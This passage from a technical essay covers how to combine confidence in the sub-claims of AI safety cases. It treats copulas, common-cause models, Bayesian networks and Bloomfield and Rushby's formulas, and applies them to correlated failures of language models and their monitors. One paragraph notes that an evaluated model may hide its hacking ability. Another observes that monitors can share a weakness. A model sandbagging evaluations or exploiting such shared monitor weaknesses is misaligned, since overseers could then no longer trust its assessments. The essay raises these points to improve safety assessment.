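The odds ratios, the measure that Bhardwaj and colleagues used to compare pairs of agents, range from 4 to 29. Tau describes the dependence between the hidden scores, which can be very different from the dependence between the claims themselves. Geenens thinks it futile to name a family for two true-or-false variables, because anyone who prefers another family can usually adjust its setting until it gives the same number. Geenens recommends reporting the odds ratio, which together with the two separate probabilities determines the whole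 joint distribution.

### Tail dependence

The families differ most in how often extreme scores occur together. Tail dependence for low scores is the probability that one score is in its lowest 1% given that the other is in its own lowest 1%, in the limit as that 1% shrinks towards zero. It is defined the same way for high scores. In the example above, the Clayton copula has a tail dependence of 0.71 for low scores and none for high ones. The Gumbel copula has 0.59 for high scores and none for low ones. The Frank copula has none at either end.

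This matters more as the claims become stronger. If low scores mean "true", a claim with confidence 0.99 is false only when its score is in the highest 1%. For two such claims with a tau of 0.5, the probability that both are false is about 0.0003 with the Clayton copula, 0.0005 with the Frank and 0.0059 with the Gumbel. The largest figure is twenty times the smallest, whereas for the weaker claims in the table it was less than twice the smallest. Confidence that both are true ranges only from 0.980 to 0.986. The choice of family is therefore a much bigger assumption for an assessor who relies on redundancy between two strong safeguards than for one who needs both claims to hold.

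The assessor could equally let low scores mean "false". Both versions describe the same two claims, but with most families they give different answers:

| Copula | Both false, if low scores mean "true" | Both false, if low scores mean "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 0.046 | 0.090 |
| Frank | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Gumbel | 0.081 | 0.060 |

The Clayton copula goes from the lowest figure to the highest because its tail dependence now applies to failures. The Frank copula gives the same figure either way because it treats both tails alike. The description "We used a Clayton copula with a tau of 0.5" is therefore incomplete, since it omits whether the copula was applied to successes or to failures. If an assessor thinks one serious problem could defeat several strong claims together, the tail dependence should apply to failures.

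### The one-factor Gaussian model

For many claims or components, the usual choice is a Gaussian copula with one shared factor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses it for the errors of language models. Each component j has a hidden variable

Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

where U is a factor shared by all the components and ξⱼ belongs to component j alone. Both follow the standard bell curve. The component fails when Zⱼ falls below a threshold, which the researcher sets to match the component's own failure rate. The number ρ is the correlation between any two hidden variables.

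The model works the same way for claims. For the three sub-claims with doubts 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the thresholds are −1.28, −1.04 and −0.84. Suppose ρ is 0.5. When the shared factor is at its average, the sub-claims are false with probabilities of 3%, 7% and 12%. When it is two standard deviations below average, the probabilities rise to 57%, 70% and 79%. Once the factor is known, the sub-claims are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Averaging the products over all values of the factor gives 0.687 for all three being true and 0.028 for all three being false, compared with 0.612 and 0.003 under the product rule.

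The correct value of ρ when fitting this model to data is the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between the hidden variables from the observed table of successes and failures. The ordinary correlation between failures is weaker because it uses only whether each hidden variable crosses its threshold. For two claims with confidence 0.90, a hidden correlation of 0.5 produces an observed correlation of only about 0.25.

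### More data around the wrong answer

A developer with test results could fit the one-factor model and report a lower confidence limit on the probability that all components succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that such a limit can become less trustworthy as the data grow. More data reduces the sampling error but not any error from choosing the wrong model. If the fitted model overstates joint success, the limit eventually settles above the true value.

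In one example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A one-factor model with a hidden correlation of 0.64 matches these figures and gives a probability of 0.392 that all three succeed. Another distribution has the same individual and pairwise rates but gives a probability of only 0.330. The linear program bounds this probability between 0.330 and 0.465, so the second distribution is the worst case.

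They then simulated missions from both distributions, 200 times at each of four sample sizes. Each time, they fitted the one-factor model and computed a lower limit that should be at or below the true value 95% of the time.

| Missions | Limit valid, model correct | Limit valid, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The linear program used by Bhardwaj and colleagues gave a valid limit in all 1,600 simulations. An earlier version of the experiment drew all its data from the one-factor model, and they now say that such a test could not have shown the effect.

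The wrong distribution was chosen to be as unfavourable as possible, so the simulation does not show how far off the model would be for real AI agents. The error could also go the other way. If the true value were 0.46, the fitted limit would be valid but too low. The simulation does show that separate and pairwise rates cannot reveal the problem, though a count of the missions in which all three components succeeded easily would. With 2,000 missions, the gap between 0.330 and 0.392 is about six times the sampling error.

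Bhardwaj and colleagues report the fitted model's result only as a diagnostic and never use it to certify a system. If the result is far from the linear program's guarantee, measuring more joint rates is probably worthwhile.

### Testing the model on 67 language models

Chen tested the one-factor model on real data and found that its accuracy depended on the kind of question. All 67 language models failed on 17 (5.2%) of the open-ended mathematics problems described earlier. Given the average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78 between language models, the one-factor model predicts that all of them would fail on about seven problems (2.1%). The observed rate was 2.5 times the predicted rate, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

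Other copulas did little better. The prediction of 2.3% mentioned earlier came from a Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair of models. A Clayton copula with strong tail dependence among failures predicted 2.6%, so the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence does not explain the shortfall.

The one-factor prediction was right for two models, as it must be when fitted to pairs, but it fell further below the observed rate of total failure as random groups of models grew larger. Chen attributes this to problems that every model fails. However many models are added, the rate of total failure cannot drop below the share of such problems, but in a one-factor model it keeps falling towards zero. Gaussian copulas cannot represent a fixed share of cases on which everything fails, while models of common causes represent it directly.

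Programming problems gave a similar result. All 18 models that Chen tested failed on 5 of 63 problems, about three times the one-factor prediction.

The multiple-choice questions gave the opposite result. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then gave the models 79 of these questions without the answer options, and a panel of five AI judges marked the answers. On 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%), every model was wrong. The subject matter had not changed, so the format must account for most of the difference. With enough models, at least one is likely to pick the right option by luck. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong on fewer than one in a million questions.

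Joint failure can still happen in a multiple-choice format. Kohli's nine judges chose among only three labels, and sometimes all nine were wrong at once. Lucky guesses are also a poor safeguard, because a monitor that flags dangerous actions by chance will also flag harmless ones by chance.

Some of the joint failures in mathematics and programming may be marking errors, and there are so few joint failures that even a handful of errors would matter. A wrong answer key, or a marking program that rejects a correct answer in an unusual form, would make every model appear to fail. Chen had to re-mark all the answers after discovering that an earlier marking program had misjudged wordy models.

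Chen also used the wrong correlation at first, the ordinary 0.53 instead of the tetrachoric 0.78. This gave a prediction of 0.16%, which made the observed rate look 32 times too high, and most of that discrepancy came from this mistake.

### Where copulas help

Copulas suit sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor varies an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. Li and colleagues use them this way for connected vehicles, where random hardware faults and cyberattacks may make each other more likely. They have no data on how closely the two are linked, so they compare five copula families over a range of dependence strengths to see how the probability of joint failure changes.

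The following table does the same for the three sub-claims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. It shows the range of results across a Clayton copula with low scores meaning "true", a Clayton copula with low scores meaning "false", and a Gumbel copula with low scores meaning "true".

| Kendall's tau | All three true | All three false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.61 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 to 0.70 | 0.009 to 0.038 |
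| 0.5 | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.022 to 0.077 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.052 to 0.098 |

If the assessor needs confidence of at least 0.60 that all three are true, every version in the table passes. If the sub-claims are redundant and the assessor needs doubt below 1%, independence passes easily, but even weak dependence fails in two of the three versions. The case then depends on near-independence, and that assumption needs evidence. The ranges cover only the forms that the assessor tried, so the only guaranteed figures are still the Fréchet bounds, which are at least 0.55 for all three being true and at most 0.10 for all three being false.

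A copula can also support an estimate when data are available to check it. A developer might fit a copula family to the rates at which pairs of filters miss the same attacks, then see whether it predicts how often three or four filters all miss the same attack. Chen's results suggest checking the largest group available.

For one-off claims, the best reason to choose a form is a causal one. Suppose three sub-claims state that an AI model cannot carry out three different stages of a cyberattack. All three may depend largely on the model's general hacking ability, which is unknown, with each stage requiring a different level of it. If ability alone determined whether the model could carry out each stage, the dependence would be as positive as possible, and confidence that all three sub-claims are true would equal the lowest confidence in any one of them, 0.80. If each stage also required some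 skills of its own, a one-factor model with ability as the shared factor would describe the dependence reasonably well. The hidden scores would then stand for something real, and the assessor could look for evidence about how much of the doubt in each claim comes from ability and how much from the separate skills.

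## Modelling the causes that sub-claims share

A copula represents how strongly sub-claims depend on one another, but not why. If an assessor can name a reason why several sub-claims might be false together, they can instead add that reason as a separate claim and judge each sub-claim twice, once assuming the new claim is true and once assuming it is false.

### Conditioning on a shared assumption

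Suppose three sub-claims state that an AI model cannot carry out three stages of a cyberattack, and one team ran the evaluations behind all of them. Each sub-claim relies on the assumption that the evaluations bring out the model's full ability. The assessor gives this assumption a probability of 0.9. If it holds, each sub-claim is true with probability 0.99, and if not, with probability 0.3. Confidence in each sub-claim is then

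0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.921

If nothing else links the sub-claims, the assessor can multiply within each case and average the results, as in the one-factor Gaussian model:

P(all true) = 0.9 × 0.99³ + 0.1 × 0.3³ = 0.876

P(all false) = 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.034

| Method | All three true | All three false |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assumption | 0.876 | 0.034 |
| Product rule | 0.781 | 0.0005 |
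| Worst case under any dependence | 0.763 | 0.079 |

If the sub-claims were redundant, the doubt would be about 70 times what the product rule gives. Nearly all of that doubt would come from the case in which the evaluations are inadequate.

Calculating confidence in a conjunction hardly requires the premise that nothing else links the sub-claims. If the assumption about the evaluations holds, the doubts about the three sub-claims add up to 0.03, so the probability that all three are true is at least 0.97. The overall confidence is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873, whatever other dependence there is. The earlier lower bound of 0.763 was smaller because it counted the doubt about the evaluations three times.

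Naming the assumption does not improve the guarantee for redundancy, since the doubt could still be 0.079, but it does rule out the product rule's figure. If the evaluations fall short, each sub-claim is false with probability 0.7, so all three must be false with probability at least 0.1. The doubt is therefore at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The 0.3 is probably the hardest number to judge, because it concerns what would be true if the evidence were no good. How much it matters depends on the structure of the argument.

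| Confidence in each sub-claim if the evaluations fall short | All three true | All three false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.873 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.876 | 0.034 |
| 0.6 | 0.895 | 0.006 |

For a conjunction, the assessor can enter zero and lose almost no confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood make the same cautious choice in their testing example. For redundancy, the doubt varies by a factor of more than fifteen across the table, so the assessor needs evidence for the figure entered.

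Naming a shared cause, unlike estimating a correlation, also lets the developer see where to look for more evidence. Removing every doubt that remains when the evaluations are sound would raise confidence in the conjunction only from 0.876 to 0.903. If work on drawing out the model's ability raised confidence that the evaluations are sound from 0.90 to 0.97, confidence in the conjunction would rise to 0.942.

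The model also correctly lowers confidence in the other sub-claims when one turns out to be false. The probability that the evaluations were sound drops from 0.90 to 0.11, and confidence in each of the other two sub-claims drops from 0.92 to 0.38. Similarly, when inspectors find a deficiency in one component, analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, raise the probability that the same deficiency affects the redundant components beside it.

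### The beta-factor model

Engineers have modelled common causes since at least the 1970s, mostly for redundant equipment such as sensors and valves. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to the root cause. In the cyber example, the root cause might be a prompt format that hides some of the model's ability, and the coupling factor would be that all three evaluations use it. Using three different formats would weaken the coupling, while finding a better format would remove the root cause and improve each evaluation individually.

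K. N. Fleming's beta-factor model of 1975 is perhaps the most common way to put numbers on this. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that defeat every component at once, and that the rest are independent. For two safeguards that each fail with probability q when needed, this gives approximately

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The table applies it to safeguards that each fail 1% of the time.

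| β | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0100% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |

With β at 5%, a third safeguard hardly helps, because no number of safeguards can bring joint failure below βq, or 0.05%.

Engineers usually choose β by judgement or from a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions about separation, diversity, training and similar matters. It gives β values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the protective action. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain its scores.

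These values should not be applied to AI systems. In the earlier experiment with pairs of AI agents, a common-cause model reproduces the joint failures only if β is nearly 0.9, even for pairs that used models from different vendors.

The model also treats every common cause as defeating all the components, so with three components it cannot represent a cause that defeats only two. This simplification is cautious when the components are redundant, but not when the claim requires all of them.

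### Common causes at the Large Hadron Collider

The original beta-factor model is for identical components. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives a formula for two different protective barriers at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN:

P(both fail) ≈ q_cc + (1 − q_cc)q₁q₂

Here q_cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each fails when no common cause is present. If q₁ and q₂ are 0.01 and q_cc is 0.001, both barriers fail with probability 0.0011, and the common cause accounts for about 91% of that. Making each barrier ten times less likely to fail on its own would reduce the total only to 0.0010.

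Sakharov warns that diverse barriers are not necessarily independent. The accelerator's monitors detect electrical faults, shifts in the beam's path and beam losses by different physical means, but several may rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Similarly, two unrelated monitors on an AI agent would share a weakness if both could only alert the same overworked reviewer.

The formula extends to the three sub-claims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Suppose a common cause that would make all three false has probability 0.05. The assessor must first remove the common cause from the doubt about each sub-claim, which leaves doubts of 0.053, 0.105 and 0.158 when the cause is absent. The probability that all three are true is then 0.95 × 0.947 × 0.895 × 0.842 = 0.678, and the probability that all three are false is 0.051. An assessor who kept the original doubts of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20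 would count the common cause twice and get 0.581 for the conjunction, which is lower than even the product rule's 0.612.

### The specification and the test oracle

A Bayesian network can represent causes that have causes of their own and claims that depend on several causes. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain statement and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Software can combine the tables to compute the probability of any statement, and update it when evidence arrives. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, because it limits how one node can affect another.

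Bloomfield and Rushby build such a network for the earlier example in which programmers and testers work from the same specification. Arrows run from the specification to the system and the test oracle, and from both of these to the test result. Another node represents the specification's testability, which is the chance that tests derived from it reveal whether it is correct. A correct specification has a 95% chance of high testability, and an incorrect one has a 20% chance. Low testability makes a faulty oracle more likely.

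| | Testability not assessed | Testability found to be high |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect system passes its tests | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct system passes its tests | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| System is correct, if it passes | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| System is correct, if it fails | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Incorrect systems pass so often because the system and the oracle share a specification. The oracle has only a 3.4% chance of being faulty overall, but a 35% chance when the system is incorrect, since a bad specification tends to cause both faults. An assessor who treated the two faults as independent would conclude that about 8% of incorrect systems pass. Finding that testability is high helps partly because it lowers the probability of a bad specification from 1% to 0.2%.

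The two figures for incorrect systems do not follow from the published tables, which give an incorrect system a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is faulty. With that 30% entry, incorrect systems pass 13.7% of the time, or 7.6% if testability is high. The published results would require an entry of about 86%. Assessing testability is worthwhile either way, but the discrepancy shows how easily a wrong number can go unnoticed, even in a five-node network.

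Bloomfield and Rushby say that a network like this cannot be derived automatically from a safety argument, because the argument does not contain the causal relationships. They recommend simpler rules as the default and networks for steps with complicated dependence. They also value the results less than what assessors learn by changing the inputs.

### What a second argument adds

Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out a similar network algebraically in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The claim is that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument, or "leg", is a long run of tests without a failure, and the other is a successful verification that the system meets its specification. The network has six variables, including whether the specification is correct and whether the test oracle is, and twelve parameters describe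 an expert's beliefs about them. Littlewood and Wright deliberately made two pessimistic assumptions, that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure and that an incorrect specification lets any system pass verification.

In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045, a large improvement but still three times the 0.014 that multiplying the doubts would give. The example relies on negative dependence. The specification and the oracle are both incorrect with probability 0.10, compared with 0.175 if they were independent. Littlewood and Wright state the covariance as 0.075, but their probabilities make it −0.075. Testers who derive an oracle from the specification should expect positive dependence.

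Another of their examples is more realistic in this respect. The expert is 80% sure of the specification and 80% sure of the oracle, and the system passes 4,602 tests. The first row below applies their formula to the independent case, and the second gives their results for positive dependence.

| Specification and oracle both incorrect | Doubt, verification only | Doubt, testing only | Doubt, both legs |
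|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (independent) | 0.12 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |

When the two are independent, adding verification to testing halves the doubt. With positive dependence, it removes only about a sixth.

### Good news that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also searched for beliefs under which favourable evidence would reduce confidence, and found several. In one case, an expert starts with confidence 0.996 in the claim. The system then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and confidence falls to 0.668.

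The expert had expected a sound system to fail about four times in 10,000 demands, which would have produced about seven failures in the tests. A faulty oracle would explain the lack of failures, so the probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. This also lowers confidence in the system itself, because the expert thinks that faults in the oracle and the specification usually occur together, and that a bad specification means a bad system.

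In another case, two pieces of evidence each raise confidence separately, but the second lowers it when added to the first.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Verification only | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

The expert thought that the system had only about a 1% chance of being perfect, and that verification against a correct specification would almost certainly reject an imperfect system. The system was therefore unlikely to pass if the specification was correct, so when it did pass, the probability that the specification was incorrect rose from 0.03% to 3.7%.

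Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold similar ones. The pessimistic assumptions also strengthen the effect, because an oracle that never reports a failure would produce a perfect record however often the system failed. Littlewood and Wright could not find a case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, and they proved that none exists when the claim is that the system never fails.

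The mechanism is plausible for AI evaluations. If a new model solves none of the hacking exercises when weaker models solve a third of them, a broken test environment or a model hiding its ability is a better explanation than a lack of skill. An assessor would be wrong to record the result as strong evidence of inability, and a network with no node for the test environment would lead to the same error.

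### When dependent evidence is worth less

Two reports that agree are usually weaker evidence if they share a source. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends who predict a storm. Each weather report is right 80% of the time, and each friend correctly passes on the report they read 80% of the time. Starting from 50%, one friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm to 68%. If the second friend agrees after reading a different weather report, the probability rises to 82%, but if both read the same one, it rises only to 76%. With a shared report, no number of agreeing friends could raise it above 80%, because the report is wrong 20% of the time.

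Two reviewers of a safety case might agree because they share evidence, talk to each other, or have the same training. These three causes can produce the same correlation, but each needs a different network, and their effects differ when the reviewers disagree or only one has reported.

Dependence can make evidence stronger. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, consider two experts who are each wrong 20% of the time when they work alone. In the dependent case, the first expert sees the second's report before writing their own. The paper assumes that seeing the report halves the first expert's error rate if that report is right and doubles it if that report is wrong.

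| Reports received | Independent experts | First expert has seen the second's report |
|---|---|---|
| First expert says yes | 80% | 84% |
| Both say yes | 94% | 90% |
| First says yes, second says no | 50% | 60% |

A single report is stronger evidence in the dependent case because it already reflects some of the other expert's knowledge. When the experts disagree, the first has seen the opposing view and rejected it, which they would rarely do if it were right. In *Dependencies in evidential reports*, Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove that such advantages can occur when reports are incomplete or contradictory. The advantage depends on how much the first expert learns from the other report, and an expert who only copied it would add nothing.

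People are poor at recognising these cases. In the 2018 experiment, when only one report had arrived or the reports conflicted, about a third of the 200 participants gave answers consistent with their own probability estimates, about the rate expected from guessing among the three options.

If an instrument's reliability is in doubt, using it twice can provide better evidence than using two different instruments. Agreement between two instruments is normally stronger evidence, but repeated positive results from one instrument also make it less likely that it produces only noise. For an AI evaluation, this reasoning applies to random noise but not to a consistent bias, which would produce the same wrong result every time.

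Pilditch and colleagues argue that networks fail once someone has combined the reports. In their example, a third friend hears both predictions and passes on a conclusion, and the network gives the same answer whether or not the first two shared a source. That result depends on the probabilities they chose for the third friend. If that friend predicted a storm only when both of the others did, the network would again give 82% and 76%. But they are right that the modeller has to know how the third friend weighs the reports, and that the network cannot determine how the friend should weigh them. An assessor who receives only a lead reviewer's summary of several evaluations has the same problem.

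### How many judgements a network needs

A node with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities. One shared cause and three sub-claims need seven numbers, the same as specifying the sub-claims' joint distribution directly. Larger arguments need fewer numbers than the direct method. For example, ten sub-claims with one shared cause need 21 instead of 1,023, or 83 if three causes each affect all ten.

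Few of these numbers come from data. Some concern situations nobody has observed, such as how a model would behave if its evaluations had missed half its abilities. The assessor can enter ranges instead of single numbers, as with the pairwise confidences.

A network also leaves out any cause that nobody thought of. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the flow of helium was substantially greater than in the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis. The analysts had considered helium releases, but not one of this size.

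Engineers partly compensate by adding a term for the causes they have not listed, which Rausand and Lundteigen call implicit modelling. Suppose the assessor in the first example allows a 2% chance that some unlisted cause makes all three sub-claims false. Confidence in the conjunction falls from 0.876 to 0.858, and the doubt under redundancy rises from 0.034 to 0.054. For three much stronger safeguards, the 2% would be nearly all of the doubt, even though it has the least evidence behind it of any number in the calculation.

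### Dependence in AI risk models

Quantitative models of AI risk face the same problem when they multiply the probabilities of successive steps towards harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticises simple methods of combining confidence in safety cases because they assume independence, and names Bayesian networks as a way to represent events that affect one another. It also describes a method that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if misuse occurs. This product does not assume independence, because each probability after the first is conditional on the previous step.

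For AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each tactic succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values to produce a distribution of total harm.

The result of any such simulation depends on whether the draws for different tactics are linked. Suppose an attack needs four tactics, and each succeeds with probability 0.5 if an AI model is highly capable and 0.1 if it is not, with both cases equally likely. All four tactics use the same model, so the simulation should draw its capability once per simulated attack. The attack's average success probability is then (0.5⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2, or 3.1%. Drawing capability separately for each tactic gives 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, about a quarter of that.

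## Rules matched to the type of argument step

A Bayesian network requires so many judgements that Bloomfield and Rushby reserve it for steps with complicated dependence. For other steps, they proposed a set of short formulas in December 2025. The assessor chooses a formula for each step according to why the step has several sub-claims. For the three sub-claims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the formulas give results from 0.761 to 0.997, so choosing the wrong formula can cause a larger error than a poor estimate of any one sub-claim.

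### Counting the concerns that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method treated every step as a conjunction and applied either the product rule or the sum of doubts. Calculated confidence fell at each step up the argument, so confidence in the main claim was always very low. They now argue that a step may have several sub-claims because each deals with a different hazard, or because each gives separate grounds for the same conclusion, in which case confidence should rise.

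A fall in confidence as sub-claims are combined can be correct. If a system is safe only when twenty hazards are all under control, and the assessor has a real 5% doubt about each, confidence is 36% if the doubts are independent and could be as low as zero if they are not. A rule that avoids this fall is right only if the parent claim can be true even when a sub-claim is false, or if the doubts overlap heavily.

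The new method starts from "concerns", which are scenarios consistent with everything the assessor knows in which the parent claim is false. Each sub-claim removes some of these concerns, and confidence in the parent claim is the share that the sub-claims remove together. That share depends on how much the sub-claims overlap, and the formulas differ in how they treat this overlap.

### Four kinds of step

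Diverse sub-claims give different grounds for the same conclusion. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the conclusion is that some software contains no unreachable code, which is hazardous because a fault might activate it. Testing gives 95% confidence in this, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that static analysis removes the same proportion of doubt whether or not testing has already removed some. It therefore removes 90% of the 5% doubt that testing leaves, leaving 0.5%. This is the product rule for redundancy, and it relies on the same independence assumption.

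Partitioned sub-claims each cover a separate part of the concerns, such as one hazard or one operating condition. Confidence in the parent is then a weighted average:

confidence(parent) = w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ

Each weight w is a part's share of the total concern or risk, and the weights add up to one. Each c is the assessor's confidence in that part. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 in the three parts give a confidence of 0.905 in the parent claim.

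Sub-claims are contained when one of them removes every concern that the others remove. The parent claim then gets the highest confidence among its sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for arguments of this kind, but the same formula gives the lower Fréchet bound for redundancy, so it is the cautious choice for diverse sub-claims when the assessor cannot justify assuming independence.

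Cumulative sub-claims build on one another, and all of them must be true. The formula is the chain rule of probability:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The table applies each formula to the common example. For the cumulative case, it uses Bloomfield and Rushby's conditional values, 0.89 for B given A and 0.95 for C given A and B.

| Sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in parent |
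|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |
| Contained | highest of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |

Their published table also gives 0.865 for the weighted average, but the formula printed beside it swaps 0.85 and 0.80, which would give 0.86.

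### Side-claims and leftover doubts

After combining the sub-claims, the assessor multiplies the result by their confidence in the side-claim. The assessor may also multiply by a factor for the strength of the inference. If confidence is 0.8 in a single sub-claim, 0.9 in the side-claim and 0.95 in the inference, confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

Multiplying gives the parent no credit when the side-claim is false. This is reasonable for a side-claim such as "the list of hazards is complete", since a missing hazard could be the one that matters. It is too harsh when the side-claim concerns independence. In their unreachable-code example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, which reduces confidence in the parent from 0.995 to about 0.895. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim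 is weak. But testing alone gave 0.95, and adding a second method cannot make the first one worse. If independence is the only thing in question, confidence in the parent is at least 0.95, however the two methods depend on each other.

The multiplication also assumes that confidence in the sub-claims would be the same if the assessor knew the side-claim to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to hold in general and advise judging the conditional confidence explicitly where it does not. The assumption makes little difference when both figures are high. With a side-claim at 0.95, multiplication lowers the cumulative result from 0.761 to 0.723, and the lowest result possible under any dependence is 0.711.

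Assessors may omit leftover doubts they have classed as negligible, or include them as further factors. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that ten minor unresolved warnings from an analysis tool might be acceptable but a hundred would not. If each warning had one chance in a thousand of hiding a serious fault, a hundred of them could add up to 10 percentage points of doubt.

### When every sub-claim is necessary

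If a parent claim is false whenever any of its sub-claims is false, it can be no more probable than its least probable sub-claim, which has confidence 0.80 in the common example. Only the cumulative result is within this limit. The values 0.865, 0.90 and 0.997 exceed it, so they are impossible under any joint distribution of the sub-claims.

Those figures apply to a different case, in which only one of the three arguments has to succeed. The probability that at least one succeeds is 0.997 if the arguments are independent, and at least 0.90 however they depend on one another.

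The 0.865 is right if exactly one part applies on any occasion. Suppose half of an AI assistant's requests concern coding, 30% concern medicine and 20% concern chemistry, and the sub-claims state that it handles each category safely. Then 0.865 is the probability that a randomly chosen request falls in a category that the assistant handles safely. It can also be the expected share of the risk that the developer has under control. Neither reading requires an assumption about dependence, because the average is the same however the claims are related. For the same reason, the average can't show how likely all three claims are to be true together. That probability is 0.55 for the disjoint doubts described earlier and 0.80 for the nested ones, but the average is 0.865 in both cases.

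The main claim of a safety case is usually stronger than a statement about one random request. A released model will receive every kind of request, and one badly handled category may make the risk unacceptable. An attacker who can find the weak category will succeed if any of the three sub-claims is false, however small that category's share of ordinary traffic. In Bloomfield and Rushby's hazard example, if safety requires all three parts to be under control, confidence lies between 0.65 and 0.80, below their 0.905.

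Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this departs from ordinary logic, in which a decomposition is a conjunction. They say confidence should instead measure the union of the concerns that the sub-claims remove. Their defence is that assessors calculate confidence last. Assessors first look for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and resolve them. They then check that the parent claim follows from its sub-claims and that they accept every sub-claim as true. In the abstract of a March 2026 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby still describe these checks as the primary criteria and the numbers as an additional tool.

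This order of work prevents an average from hiding a sub-claim that assessors believe to be false. The limit of 0.80 still applies, because accepting a claim with confidence 0.80 leaves a doubt of 0.20. If acceptance removed that doubt, there would be nothing left to calculate. Bloomfield and Rushby also define confidence as the assessor's probability that a claim is true, so 0.865 must obey the rules of probability.

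The mistake is easy to make. Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for a software-testing example, and they also draw an ordinary argument for it with three sub-claims: the software passed its tests (97%), the specification is correct (99%) and the test oracle is correct (92%). They average the three and get 96%. But the argument as drawn needs all three sub-claims, which are not separate parts of a risk, so it holds with probability between 0.88 and 0.92. Software can be correct even if its oracle is not, so confidence in the software might still be 96%, but the average does not support that figure.

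Such differences affect decisions. For weighing the consequences of a wrong argument, Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + doubt × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 0.1% if the argument is right and 10% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.13% at a confidence of 0.997, 1.4% at 0.865, and 4.6% at 0.55, the lower bound for the conjunction. An assessor who used the formula for diverse sub-claims on a conjunction could understate the risk by a factor of 35.

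To choose a formula, the assessor can imagine that one sub-claim is false and the others are true. If the parent claim would still be true whichever sub-claim was false, the sub-claims are redundant. If the parent claim would be false, the step is a conjunction, and the assessor needs the chain rule or the bounds. If whether it would be true depends on which situation arises, a weighted average may be right. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several formulas when the dependence is unclear, but that helps only if all of them fit the logic of the step.

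### Judging a chain of conditional probabilities

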